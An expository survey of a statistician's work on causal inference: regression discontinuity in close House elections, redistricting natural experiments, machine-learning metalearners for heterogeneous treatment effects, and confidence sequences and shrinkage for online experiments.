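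His next major election paper was about regression discontinuity, a method for studying a treatment that depends on a sharp cut-off. Psychologists first used it in 1960 to study a scholarship that went to every student above a certain test mark. Students just above and just below the mark are probably much alike, since a lucky guess could have decided which side they fell on. If later achievement jumps exactly at the cut-off, the scholarship is the likely cause.

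Write Z for the mark, c for the cut-off and Y for later achievement. The estimated effect is

τ = lim(z↓c) E[Y | Z = z] − lim(z↑c) E[Y | Z = z]

The first term is the average outcome as the mark approaches the cut-off from above, and the second is the average as it approaches from below. The estimate is right if average potential outcomes change smoothly around the cut-off, so that only the scholarship jumps there. It applies only to students near the cut-off, and the effect on top students could be quite different.

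In an election, the vote margin replaces the test mark and the cut-off is zero. In *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections* (2008), the economist David Lee argued that the final count always contains some luck, such as rain in a town that favors one candidate, so the winning party in very close races is as good as random. Lee estimated that winning a House seat raised a party's vote share at the next election by more than 7 percentage points and its chance of winning by 35 points.

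This is the party's advantage, which differs from the politician's. In *Regression discontinuity designs*, Gelman (2011) imagined a Congress whose members could serve only one term. No incumbent would run again, but a party might still gain from already holding the seat.

More than 20 papers had applied the method to elections by the time Caughey and Sekhon (2011) checked its main assumption in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*. They corrected Lee's data, added dozens of variables and extended the period to 1942–2008. If the assumption held, bare winners and bare losers should have had similar covariates before the election. In particular, the Democrats should already have held about the same share of the seats they narrowly won as of the seats they narrowly lost.

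| Winning margin | Races | Already Democratic, among narrow Democratic losses | Already Democratic, among narrow Democratic wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 320 | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Under 1 point | 167 | 27% | 55% | 28 points |
| Under 0.5 points | 85 | 19% | 58% | 39 points |
| Under 0.25 points | 45 | 18% | 54% | 36 points |

The gap roughly triples as the margin narrows, although it should shrink. In the 85 races decided by less than half a point, the party that already held the seat won 59 times. If each race were a coin toss, that party would win at least 59 of them about 3 times in 10,000.

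Other information also predicted the winners. *Congressional Quarterly*, a magazine that rates races in October, favoured one side in 44 of these contests, and that side won 31 of them. In almost 80% of close races one candidate had much more political experience, and that candidate won 70% of the time. Even in races the magazine rated as toss-ups, two-thirds of the narrow winners had spent more money than their opponents.

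Earlier researchers had looked for imbalances and missed them. One test was whether Democrats in general won more than their share of close races. They didn't, because each party had an edge in its own seats and the two edges cancelled out. Lee had fitted a fourth-degree curve to races at all margins, and races within half a point of a tie barely affect such a curve. Third-degree and seventh-degree curves did show a jump, and Lee had given no strong reason to prefer the fourth-degree one.

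Caughey and Sekhon then looked for the cause by reading news reports on a random sample of 75 races with margins under 0.75 points. About half had recounts, but only three recounts changed the winner, all in the incumbent's favour, so recounts may account for a little of the pattern. Credible signs of organised fraud were rare. Although they said they hadn't settled the matter, they thought the most likely explanation was that strong campaigns watch the vote come in and make a last effort when they are slightly behind, for example by driving supporters to the polls or asking a friendly judge to keep a polling place open.

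It is also unclear how far the imbalance distorts Lee's estimate. Seats change hands in national swings, so a party tends to hold on narrowly in its bad years and may recover at the next election, which would make winning look more valuable than it is. But about 20% of incumbents who barely survived retired at the next election, while none of the successful challengers did, and this lowers the estimate. Adjusting for the measured differences sometimes shrank the effect but hardly ever removed it. Caughey and Sekhon concluded that the true advantage could be a fraction of the estimate. They still thought the method relied on weaker assumptions than the regressions political scientists had used before.

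### Forty thousand other races

If well-organised candidates can influence close results, the problem should appear in other elections too. In *On The Validity Of The Regression Discontinuity Design For Estimating Electoral Effects* (2013, final version 2015), Eggers, Folke and colleagues looked for it in 20 settings in ten countries, including state legislatures, British local councils and Mexican mayors. For each setting, they tested whether winning an election appeared to affect who had won the previous one. Since a later win can't change an earlier result, any apparent effect would mean that narrow winners and losers already differed.

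Only the House after the Second World War showed a consistent imbalance. The House from 1880 to 1944 didn't, and none of 96 tests outside the United States gave a p-value below 0.05. The data cover 41,124 races with margins under 10 points, but only 4,212 were within one point, and some settings had too few of these to support firm conclusions. Still, a general imbalance as strong as the one in the postwar House would have been hard to miss in the larger datasets.

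Eggers and colleagues also doubted the explanation about last-minute efforts. For that explanation to hold, a campaign would have to predict its vote share to within about a quarter of a point and try harder at 49.9% than at 49.7% or 50.1%. In a 2012 survey, campaign workers misjudged their results by 8 points on average. This is good evidence against efforts planned weeks ahead. It is weaker evidence against efforts made on election day in response to turnout reports, although a quarter of a point would be very precise even then.

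They added that the many imbalances in the House reflect a single imbalance in which party held the seat. After they controlled for that, the differences in money, experience and race ratings were no longer statistically significant. Because they found no convincing mechanism, they concluded that the House result was most likely due to chance. Across 20 independent settings, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05 by luck alone, and an 18% chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.01.

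That calculation makes the chance explanation look stronger than it is. The 20 settings are not independent, since they include the House and the Canadian Commons three times each, once for the whole period and once for each of two parts. The p-values for the post-war House also ranged from 0.07 to below 0.001, depending on the method. At 0.001, the probability of at least one such result among 20 settings is only about 2%. Chance remains possible, but the case for it seems to rest more on the failure of other explanations than on support from the data.

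Part of the disagreement was about what the method requires. De la Cuesta and Imai (2016), in *Misunderstandings about the Regression Discontinuity Design in the Study of Close Elections*, distinguish "as-if random" assignment near the cut-off from the weaker assumption that potential outcomes are continuous there. A party that did well last time tends to do well again, so within any window the winners will look a bit stronger than the losers even if there is no jump at the cut-off. In a plain comparison of averages, this slope can look like a jump. That doesn't fully explain the House result, because Eggers and colleagues mostly found the imbalance in who had held the seat even when they used methods that allow for a slope.

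Researchers have settled on the compromise that the design fails in House elections but seems generally valid in others (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2016). Caughey and Sekhon had suggested something similar, that state legislative and statewide races might come nearer to random. De Magalhães, Hangartner and colleagues (2025) later compared close-election estimates with experimental benchmarks in *When Can We Trust Regression Discontinuity Design Estimates from Close Elections*. The usual calculations differed little when the outcome followed a nearly straight line near the cut-off, but the choice between them mattered more when it curved. Nobody has yet convincingly explained the pattern in the post-war House.

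### Random assignment of the wrong people

After reading a draft of the House paper, Gelman advised Caughey and Sekhon to give it a more general title, because he thought its main contribution was to the study of natural experiments, in which an outside event, rather than the researcher, sorts people into groups haphazardly. Sekhon was already working on a paper about natural experiments with Rocío Titiunik. An early version of that paper, titled "Exploiting Tom DeLay", won the Durr Award in 2009.

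In *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments*, published in 2012, Sekhon and Titiunik show that a comparison based on an outside event can be wrong even if the event really was random. Their main case is redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries. Political scientists had used it to measure the personal vote, the extra support a representative gets from voters who already know them. Suppose a new map moves some voters from district A to district B. In the next election they face the same incumbent, challenger and campaign as B's long-standing voters, but they don't know the incumbent yet. Earlier researchers took the difference between the two groups' votes as the personal vote.

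Now suppose the mapmakers chose by lottery which of A's voters to move to B. The moved voters would be similar to those who stayed in A, but not necessarily to B's long-standing voters, who were never in the lottery. The voters from A may have had a representative of a different party or ethnicity for years, which could affect how they see the new one. Comparing them with the voters who stayed in A solves that problem but creates another, because the two groups now vote in different districts with different candidates.

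Sekhon and Titiunik's solution requires two new maps in a row. The first moves some voters from district A to district B, and the second moves another group from A to B one election later. In the election after the second move, both groups vote in B, but the early movers have already had one election with B's incumbent. The comparison still assumes that, without the moves, the two groups' support for their incumbents would have followed the same trend.

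Texas redrew its congressional map for 2002 and again for 2004. In both Texas and California, mapmakers were more likely to move areas where the incumbent had done badly. Because the moves weren't random, the two researchers used genetic matching on ten measures of past votes, turnout and registration. They then ran the kind of placebo test that Sekhon had demanded of others. In 2002, before the new boundaries existed, areas that would move in 2004 should have voted like similar areas that would not. The difference was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.0.

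When the new incumbent belonged to the same party as the old one, early movers' support for the new incumbent was 0.6 points higher than late movers' in 2004, and the confidence interval included zero. When the party changed, the gap was 11.9 points in 2004 and 3.9 in 2006. Voters seem to need time to get used to a representative from the other party, but having one election to get to know a representative from the same party made no detectable difference.

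The logical objection to the older comparison doesn't depend on the data, but the Texas data don't show that the comparison misleads in practice. With similar matching, it gave a same-party effect of 0.2 points, also indistinguishable from zero. In California, which had only one new map and so allowed only the older comparison, the effect was 2.2 points in 2002. The new design measures only what an incumbent gains in a single election cycle, and its main same-party result rests on 166 observations.

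Sekhon and Titiunik also raise a similar concern about a study of elections in India, where some seats were reserved for women by lottery. A researcher had used the lottery to study whether women kept winning after the reservation ended. Sekhon and Titiunik argue that even with a lottery, this comparison needed an additional and doubtful assumption, and they found weaker evidence for the effect than the original study had reported.

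They later worked with John Henderson on *Cause or Effect* (2016), which used redistricting to study turnout. California's mapmakers had moved Hispanic voters who were less likely to vote into districts with Hispanic majorities, which could easily distort a simple before-and-after comparison. After correcting for this with a version of genetic matching, the researchers found that moving to a district with a Hispanic incumbent had little effect on Hispanic turnout.

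In *Natural Experiments*, Titiunik (2021) went further, arguing that natural experiments differ from randomised trials in kind, not just in degree. She still prefers them to ordinary observational studies, partly because an outside event separates "before" from "after" more clearly, which makes placebo tests easier to run.

David Freedman, a Berkeley statistician, shared this suspicion of convenient assumptions and spent years criticising social scientists for relying on regression models whose assumptions they had not checked. In 2010, two years after Freedman died, Sekhon, David Collier and Philip Stark published a collection of his essays, *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*. An article by Freedman and Sekhon on bias in a common model for yes-or-no outcomes came out the same year.

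## Machine learning to estimate who benefits from a treatment, 2013 to 2019

Freedman also distrusted regression in randomised experiments. In 2008 he criticised the common use of regression to correct experimental results for chance differences between the groups, since the correction can make an estimate less precise. Over the next decade Sekhon worked with Bin Yu, a Berkeley statistician, on safer ways to make the correction. Their work on average effects led them to the harder problem of estimating effects that differ from person to person.

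### Adjusting a randomised experiment

Random assignment can still, by chance, put more of the sickest patients in one group. Post-stratification, which Sekhon and Yu analysed with Luke Miratrix in 2013, is a simple correction. The researcher sorts people into groups by a covariate, finds the difference between treated and untreated people within each group, and averages the differences:

τ̂ = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × (treated average in group k − untreated average in group k)

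Here nₖ is the number of people in group k and n is the number in the whole experiment. Sekhon and three co-authors explain in *Worth Weighting?* (2017) that precision improves most when outcomes differ a lot between the groups.

Adjusting treatment effect estimates gets difficult with many covariates. When there are more covariates than people, an ordinary regression can fit the data perfectly and still be useless, because it has mostly fitted noise. Bloniarz, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Lasso adjustments of treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments*, instead used the lasso, a regression that penalizes the size of its coefficients and sets most of them to zero. Sekhon and Yu were among the five authors.

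They tried the lasso on a British trial of pulmonary artery catheters, the heart-monitoring tubes Sekhon had studied in his earlier matching work. The trial had 1,013 patients and 1,172 covariates, including combinations such as age multiplied by risk of death. By chance, the control patients had a slightly higher risk of death from the start, which made the catheter look better than it was. Its estimated effect was −0.13 years of life in full health without adjustment, −0.27 with post-stratification into four risk groups, and −0.33 with the lasso.

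The lasso also made the confidence interval about 20% narrower. The trial would have needed over 50% more patients to narrow it that much without the lasso. The interval still included zero, so the trial had not shown that the catheter helped or harmed patients.

The covariates that the lasso picked changed from one simulated random assignment to another. Bloniarz and colleagues therefore warned against reading them as evidence of who benefits, and left open how best to estimate differences in benefit.

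### Why ordinary prediction isn't enough

A treatment with an average effect of zero may do nothing, or it may help half the patients and harm the other half. Statisticians call such differences between patients heterogeneous treatment effects. Comparing death rates within each kind of patient revealed them in the earlier drug example, but a researcher with 20 covariates needs a model.

Machine learning models are usually trained on examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat". Nobody can label a person with their treatment effect, because one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. Predicting the outcome is a different task from estimating the effect. A model might predict very accurately that Jane will vote without showing whether a visit would change that, and a campaign that visited the people most likely to vote would waste most of its time.

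Künzel and Sekhon wrote *Metalearners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects using machine learning* (2019) with Yu and Peter Bickel, also of Berkeley. The paper addresses how to estimate who benefits from a treatment. The preprint (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) includes an example of how little the data can reveal about one person. Suppose everyone's outcome is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The data would look the same whether the treatment did nothing or reversed everyone's outcome, even though the individual effects would be completely different.

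The researchers therefore estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among people with the same covariates x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

It is zero in both worlds. It also has the smallest expected squared error of any available guess for one person's effect.

### The S-, T- and X-learners

A metalearner estimates the CATE by splitting the task into ordinary prediction problems, which any machine-learning method can solve. The researchers call the chosen method the base learner.

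The S-learner ("single") fits one model, μ̂, that predicts the outcome from the covariates and the treatment. It then makes two predictions for each person, one with the treatment switched on and one with it switched off:

τ̂_S(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

Since the treatment is just one more input, the model may drop it, and the estimated effect is then zero for everyone.

The T-learner ("two") fits one model to the treated people, μ̂₁, and another to the untreated, μ̂₀, and subtracts:

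τ̂_T(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

This can't ignore the treatment, but any mistake in either model goes straight into the estimated effect. The X-learner starts with the same two models and then uses each group to fill in what is missing in the other:

1. Fit μ̂₀ to the untreated people and μ̂₁ to the treated people.
2. Estimate an effect for each person. For a treated person it is D¹ = Y − μ̂₀(X), the real outcome minus the predicted outcome without treatment. For an untreated person it is D⁰ = μ̂₁(X) − Y.
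3. Fit a model that predicts D¹ from the covariates of the treated people, called τ̂₁(x), and another that predicts D⁰ from those of the untreated people, called τ̂₀(x).
4. Combine them: τ̂(x) = g(x) × τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) × τ̂₁(x).

The weight g is usually the estimated propensity score.

In a made-up example, 10 out of 100 workers take a training course that would raise anyone's weekly pay by $50. Without the course, the half of the workers who are under 35 earn $400 and the other half earn $600. Five from each half take it. The 90 workers who don't take the course are enough to show the pay difference between the age groups clearly. With only ten workers who do, a cautious analyst fits the simplest model, a single average of $550.

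| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pay without the course, μ̂₀ | $400 | $600 |
| Predicted pay with the course, μ̂₁ | $550 | $550 |
| Actual pay with the course | $450 | $650 |
| T-learner, μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ | +$150 | −$50 |
| τ̂₁, from the treated workers | +$50 | +$50 |
| τ̂₀, from the untreated workers | +$150 | −$50 |
| X-learner, 0.1 × τ̂₀ + 0.9 × τ̂₁ | +$60 | +$40 |

According to the T-learner, the course helps young workers a lot and harms older ones. This pattern comes entirely from the crude model of the treated workers. The estimate τ̂₁ avoids that model, because it compares the real pay of treated workers with predictions based on the large control group. The propensity score is 0.1, so τ̂₁ gets 90% of the weight and the X-learner is only $10 off. With equal weights, the answers would have been $100 and $0. (Real analysts could probably spot one age difference among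 ten people, but not the joint influence of 20 covariates.)

The X-learner's gain depends on the effect being simpler than the outcomes, as it is here, where pay varies with age but the effect doesn't. Künzel and colleagues prove a version of this for effects that follow a straight line and outcomes that can follow any curve that isn't too steep. With one covariate and ten times as many treated people, the upper bound on the T-learner's squared error falls by a factor of about 4.6, and the X-learner's falls by a factor of 10. The X-learner's improvement requires a very large control group, on the order of 32,000 people for 1,000 treated.

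### Six simulations

The preprint compares the three methods on six kinds of artificial data, where the true effects are known. The researchers ran each simulation 30 times, with two base learners, random forests and BART, which adds up many small decision trees.

| Simulation | True effect | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1: only 1% treated | 8 for some people, 0 for the rest | X-learner |
| 2 and 3: half treated | As complicated as the outcomes | T-learner and X-learner |
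| 4 and 5: half treated | Zero for everyone | S-learner, then X-learner |
| 6: treatment depends on a covariate | Zero for everyone | S-learner usually ahead of X-learner, T-learner behind |

The S-learner does well when the treatment has no effect, because it is then correct to ignore the treatment. The T-learner does well when treated and untreated outcomes follow unrelated patterns, so that data on one group don't help predict outcomes in the other. The X-learner was never the worst of the three. Unless there is good reason to think that most effects are zero, the researchers recommend the X-learner, with BART for small datasets and random forests for larger ones.

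They also tried 1,000 settings of each method on two of the simulations. With the right settings, the X-learner could match either of the other two methods, but no single choice of settings was best for both simulations. This matters in practice because someone with real data can't check the estimates against the true effects to see which settings work.

### A letter about the neighbours

The first real dataset came from a 2006 experiment in Michigan by Gerber, Green and a colleague. They sent registered voters a letter that listed the voting records of their household and neighbours, and promised an updated list after the next election. The letter went to 38,218 people and raised turnout by an average of 8.1 percentage points compared with a control group of 191,243.

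Künzel and colleagues used the X-learner with seven covariates, mostly past turnout. The letter had the largest effect on people who had voted in three of five earlier elections, and a much smaller effect on those who had voted in none or all of them. Presumably the most regular voters were going to vote anyway. A campaign with a limited number of letters should therefore send them to people in the middle of this range. Some evidence also suggested that the letter put off a small number of people who had voted only once.

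The S- and T-learners gave almost the same results, so the choice of method hardly matters with this much data and so few covariates. To test the methods with less data, the researchers treated the T-learner's estimates as the truth and drew smaller samples. In those samples, the X-learner was the most accurate and the T-learner the least.

The evidence that the letter backfired is weaker, because it depends on confidence intervals for individual estimates. In a simulation based on the same experiment, with 50,000 people, none of the methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time. The researchers suspect that the estimates are biased and that making intervals by refitting the model on many resampled datasets doesn't correct the bias.

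In another test, Künzel and colleagues put everyone aged 30 to 40 in the control group, which left no information about the letter's effect at that age. The intervals for these people should have become extremely wide, but they became narrower. Künzel and colleagues advise great caution with data that don't come from an experiment, and they suggest confirming any subgroup finding on separate data or in a new experiment.

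### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The second dataset was from Miami, where David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether a ten-minute conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people. They invited 68,378 registered voters to an apparently unrelated online survey and randomly assigned 913 respondents to the conversation and 912 to one about recycling. The final sample had only 501 people, but it had 26 covariates, including earlier answers that predicted later ones very well. Sekhon helped develop this type of experiment and published a paper on its design with both researchers in 2017.

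The conversation raised tolerance by 0.22 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Broockman and Kalla had found no sign that the effect differed between people. The X-learner's results suggested that only some people had changed their minds, and that their covariates could identify them. The T-learner's results were similar, though its estimates were more spread out.

The S-learner estimated an effect close to zero for nearly everyone, which must be wrong on average because the experiment had measured a clear effect. Its decision trees rarely used the treatment variable because the earlier survey answers predicted the outcome so well. This is strong evidence against using the S-learner on data of this kind. The evidence that only some people responded to the treatment is weaker, because it comes from 501 people and relies on the same kind of confidence intervals that had failed in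 the Michigan simulation.

### The R-learner and the DR-learner

Two newer methods improve on the X-learner in some situations. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, proposed the R-learner. It first predicts each person's outcome from their covariates without using the treatment, m̂(X), and their chance of treatment, ê(X). It then looks for the effect function τ that makes this sum as small as possible, usually with a penalty for complexity:

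Σ [ (Y − m̂(X)) − (T − ê(X)) × τ(X) ]²

In the training example, workers under 35 earn $405 on average, including those who took the course. A young worker who took it earned $450, $45 more than that average. Dividing $45 by 1 − 0.1 gives the correct effect, $50.

Nie and Wager show that errors in the X-learner's first stage can carry over into its final estimate. If μ̂₀ is slightly too low and μ̂₁ is too high by the same amount, every imputed effect and the final estimate are too high by that amount. Small first-stage errors affect the R-learner much less. They prove that the error of one version of the R-learner shrinks as fast as it would if the researcher had known the true m and e. They add that the two methods become almost the same when the control group is vastly larger than the treated group.

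In their simulations, the R-learner performed especially well when confounding was complicated and the treatment effect was simple. The T-learner did best when outcomes in the treated and control groups were unrelated, and most methods did reasonably well in a simulated randomised trial. None of the simulations had a very small treated group, the setting where the X-learner is strongest.

The DR-learner is doubly robust, like the weighting method that Diamond and Sekhon mentioned. Kennedy analyses it in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020), noting that none of the 2019 metalearners has this property. It calculates a value for each person and then predicts that value from the covariates:

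μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + T × (Y − μ̂₁(X)) ÷ ê(X) − (1 − T) × (Y − μ̂₀(X)) ÷ (1 − ê(X))

For the 45 young workers who didn't take the course, the formula gives $150. For the five who did, it gives 150 + (450 − 550) ÷ 0.1, or −$850. The average over all 50 is exactly $50, even though the model of treated workers was wrong, because the chance of treatment was right. But the formula multiplies the treated workers' errors by ten, and it takes a lot of data to find a pattern across many covariates when the values are either −$850 or $150.

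### Where the methods stand in 2026

The X-learner is still a good choice when one group is much smaller than the other. *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* reports simulations by Okasa with 100 covariates, 95 of them irrelevant. He recommends the X-learner when one group makes up at least 85% of the sample. At 75%, he prefers it for samples of up to 2,000 people and the DR-learner for 8,000 or more. For groups of equal size, he recommends the DR-learner or the R-learner.

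More recent work mostly supports keeping the X-learner in use. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) uses the X- and R-learners as baselines because both did well in earlier simulations. *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (2026), a study of an online job marketplace, compared the methods' rankings of cases by estimated effect. The X- and R-learners agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.74 on the main outcome and 0.89 on a second one. A method based on causal forests, which adapt their trees to look for differences in effects, had a correlation of only 0.35 with the X-learner on the main outcome, where positive results were rare. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is accurate, since both could make the same mistake.

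Researchers still lack a reliable way to measure the uncertainty of these estimates. *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026) describes this as a gap in the classical metalearners and notes that the usual resampling method is sensitive to outliers. It also cites Curth and van der Schaar's argument that many apparent differences between methods depend on the choice of test data.

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, use machine learning to sort people into groups by predicted effect. They then estimate the average effect in each group and how the most and least affected people differ. This doesn't give precise estimates for individuals, but it seems a better basis for decisions when the intervals for individual effects can't be trusted.

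The X-learner has spread beyond political science. Stata's *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with S, T and X learners using h2oml* (2025) introduces it to users of that statistics package. Medical researchers chose it for *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a kidney disease, partly because the treatment groups were unequal. That study used past patient records, so its results depend on the assumption that no important confounder is missing.

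Sekhon has helped maintain free software for this work since 2018. His CV lists causalToolbox, which estimates heterogeneous effects, and Rforestry, which fits random forests and "linear trees". An ordinary decision tree predicts one average for everyone in the same final group, while a linear tree fits a straight-line model within each group, which suits outcomes that change gradually. He published a paper on these trees with Künzel and two others in 2022. In 2019 he and Künzel also worked with the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel on neural networks that apply what they learn about effects in one experiment to another.

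## Statistics for data that arrive over time, 2018 to 2023

In the turnout and prejudice experiments, the researchers collected all their data before analysing them. Companies that test changes to a website get new results every minute and usually monitor them as they arrive. From 2018, when he also began working at Bridgewater, Sekhon co-wrote three papers on experiments of this kind and a fourth on economic records that span decades.

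### Why checking early causes false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there isn't one, assuming the data are tested only once. If researchers test the data as they come in and stop at the first significant result, each additional test raises the chance of a false positive.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) lists the false-positive rates for repeated, equally spaced tests of the data when two treatments work equally well.

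| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks at the data, a false positive is certain eventually. Ten tests on separate data would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive, but here each look reuses the earlier data, so the chance rises more slowly.

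Medical researchers commonly analysed results before a trial ended. They had done so in 33 of the 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, and most had no rule for when to stop. He proposed a stricter significance threshold at each look, 0.0158 for five looks and 0.0106 for ten. In one lymphoma trial, the p-value at the fifth look was about 0.04, which would have been significant in an ordinary test but not under Pocock's threshold. His method requires researchers to decide the number of looks in advance, but most companies run online tests with little formal planning.

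### A guarantee that covers every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point in the series. If θ is the true value and CIₜ is the interval after t observations, the two guarantees are:

- ordinary confidence interval: for each t, P(θ is in CIₜ) ≥ 0.95
- confidence sequence: P(for every t, θ is in CIₜ) ≥ 0.95

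The only difference, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, is that "for every t" has moved inside the probability.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments and checks them all daily. On any given day, about 50 of the ordinary intervals will miss the true value. Which ones miss will change from day to day, so many more than 50 will be wrong at some point. With confidence sequences, on average no more than 50 of the experiments will ever show a wrong interval, however long they run. The company can therefore stop an experiment whenever it likes, even if it stops because the result looks good.

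The idea goes back at least to 1967, when Darling and Robbins published on it. Sekhon and three colleagues developed versions that require weaker assumptions and give narrower intervals.

### The gambler who starts with one dollar

The mathematics is easiest to see as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt and plays games that are fair or slightly unfavourable. The gambler's wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale: it never falls below zero, and its expected value after the next game is never higher than its current value. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich:

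P(wealth ever reaches a) ≤ starting wealth ÷ a

The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching $20. Expected wealth can't rise above $1, so the chance of quitting with $20, multiplied by $20, can't be more than $1.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, turn this into a statement about data. Take a fair coin that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let Sₜ be the total score after t tosses. The gambler's wealth is

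Lₜ = exp(λSₜ − λ²t ÷ 2)

where λ sets the size of the bets. With λ = 0.1, heads multiplies the wealth by about 1.0997 and tails by about 0.9003, so on average the gambler loses a tiny amount. Wealth reaches $20 when Sₜ is at least ln(20) ÷ 0.1 + 0.05t, or about 30 + 0.05t. The chance that the score ever crosses this line, over an unlimited number of tosses, is therefore at most 5%.

Howard and colleagues show that about twenty earlier results fit this pattern, and they strengthen each one. Hoeffding's inequality from 1963, for example, gives at most a 5% chance that the score is above 77.4 at toss 1,000. If λ is 0.0774, the gambler's line passes through that point, and the same 5% limit applies to the chance that the score ever goes above the line.

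### How wide the intervals are

A straight line has a drawback. Dividing 30 + 0.05t by t gives a margin for the average score, and that margin never falls below 0.05. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, solve this by dividing time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. They choose a suitable line for each period and share out the 5% error allowance among them. A smooth curve over the lines gives this interval:

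average ± 1.7 × √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4 ÷ α)) ÷ t )

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. The formula holds for independent observations whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At 1,000 observations, the sum in the outer brackets is 2.03 + 3.84 = 5.87, so the margin is 1.7 × √(5.87 ÷ 1,000) = 0.130. The ordinary margin is 1.96 ÷ √1,000 = 0.062.

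Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity is essential. They usually prefer a "normal mixture", which averages the gambler's wealth over many values of λ. Its margin is

√( (t + ρ) × ln((t + ρ) ÷ (α²ρ)) ) ÷ t

and ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. A ρ of 122 suits 1,000 observations.

| Observations | Ordinary interval | Stitched lines | Normal mixture, ρ = 122 |
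|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.196 | ±0.399 | ±0.382 |
| 1,000 | ±0.062 | ±0.130 | ±0.096 |
| 10,000 | ±0.020 | ±0.042 | ±0.032 |
| 100,000 | ±0.006 | ±0.014 | ±0.011 |

Because of the extra width, an analyst who wants a margin of 0.062 needs about 2,400 observations with a well-tuned mixture, compared with 1,000 for a single planned test. But the analyst doesn't have to choose the final sample size or a stopping rule in advance. If the true average is 0.2, the mixture will typically rule out zero after about 260 observations, and the experiment can end there. If the result is still unclear after 1,000 observations, the experiment can continue.

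A team that can plan when to look at its data should probably do so. With ten planned looks, Pocock's threshold gives a margin of about 0.081 at the last look, narrower than the mixture's 0.096. Howard and colleagues accept that such methods give tighter intervals, but the methods depend on approximations and don't allow continuous monitoring.

Those approximations can fail when the outcome is rare, as purchases on a website often are. In simulations where only 1% of observations were positive, a method similar to one used by a commercial testing platform gave intervals that were too narrow and produced too many false positives. For outcomes with known upper and lower limits, Howard and colleagues offer a version that estimates the variation from the data. Its intervals were only slightly wider in large samples, and it controlled the error rate.

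They apply this version to treatment effects. For each new person, they calculate the same quantity as the DR-learner, but use the true chance of treatment, which the experimenter knows. Any machine-learning model can supply the outcome predictions, and inaccurate predictions only make the intervals wider. In a simulated experiment, the intervals were about twice as wide as ordinary ones at sample sizes from 100 to 100,000 people. The ordinary intervals missed the true effect at many points during the experiment.

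An exact guarantee is usually impossible in observational studies. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the approach to such cases with a guarantee that holds approximately in large samples.

### Picking the best of many messages

Confidence sequences address the problem of checking one comparison repeatedly. A similar problem arises when a company tests dozens of versions of a message, even if it checks each result only once. The version with the best result probably benefited from luck, so its true effect is likely to be smaller than it looks.

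Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, correct for this by moving every result towards the average. The first two worked at Facebook. Their formula is a version of the James-Stein estimator, which builds on a surprising result that Charles Stein published in 1956: when someone estimates several averages at once, using each group's own average is not the most accurate method overall. For version k, with observed result mₖ and standard error σₖ, the new estimate is

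m̄ + (1 − ξₖ) × (mₖ − m̄), where ξₖ = σₖ² × (K − 3) ÷ s², up to a maximum of 1

K is the number of versions, m̄ is their average, and s² is the sum of their squared distances from it.

Suppose 11 versions of a message persuade 2.5% of people on average, and the best one persuades 3.1%. Each standard error is 0.3 points and s² is 1.44. Then ξ = 0.09 × 8 ÷ 1.44 = 0.5, so the best version's estimate falls halfway to the average, to 2.8%. More data would reduce the standard errors and therefore the correction. With only three versions, K − 3 is zero, so the estimates don't change.

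They tested it on 17 Facebook experiments from April to June 2017, with 3 to 72 versions each and more than 20 million people in total. The messages included requests to update the app or start a charity fundraiser. The researchers treated the observed results as the truth and simulated new experiments a fifth of the size. Squared error fell by 15% on average and by about half in two of the experiments. It didn't rise in any of the 17.

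Shrinkage improved the estimates for about 85% of the individual versions. The estimates that got worse were mostly for extreme versions, including some of the best performers, and their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Dimmery and colleagues also simulated experiments that run in batches and send more people to the versions that seem most likely to be best. In these simulations, shrinkage still typically cut the total loss from showing people inferior versions by about 10%. Early on it often chose the best version less frequently, because it spread people over several good candidates, but by the end it usually chose the best one more often.

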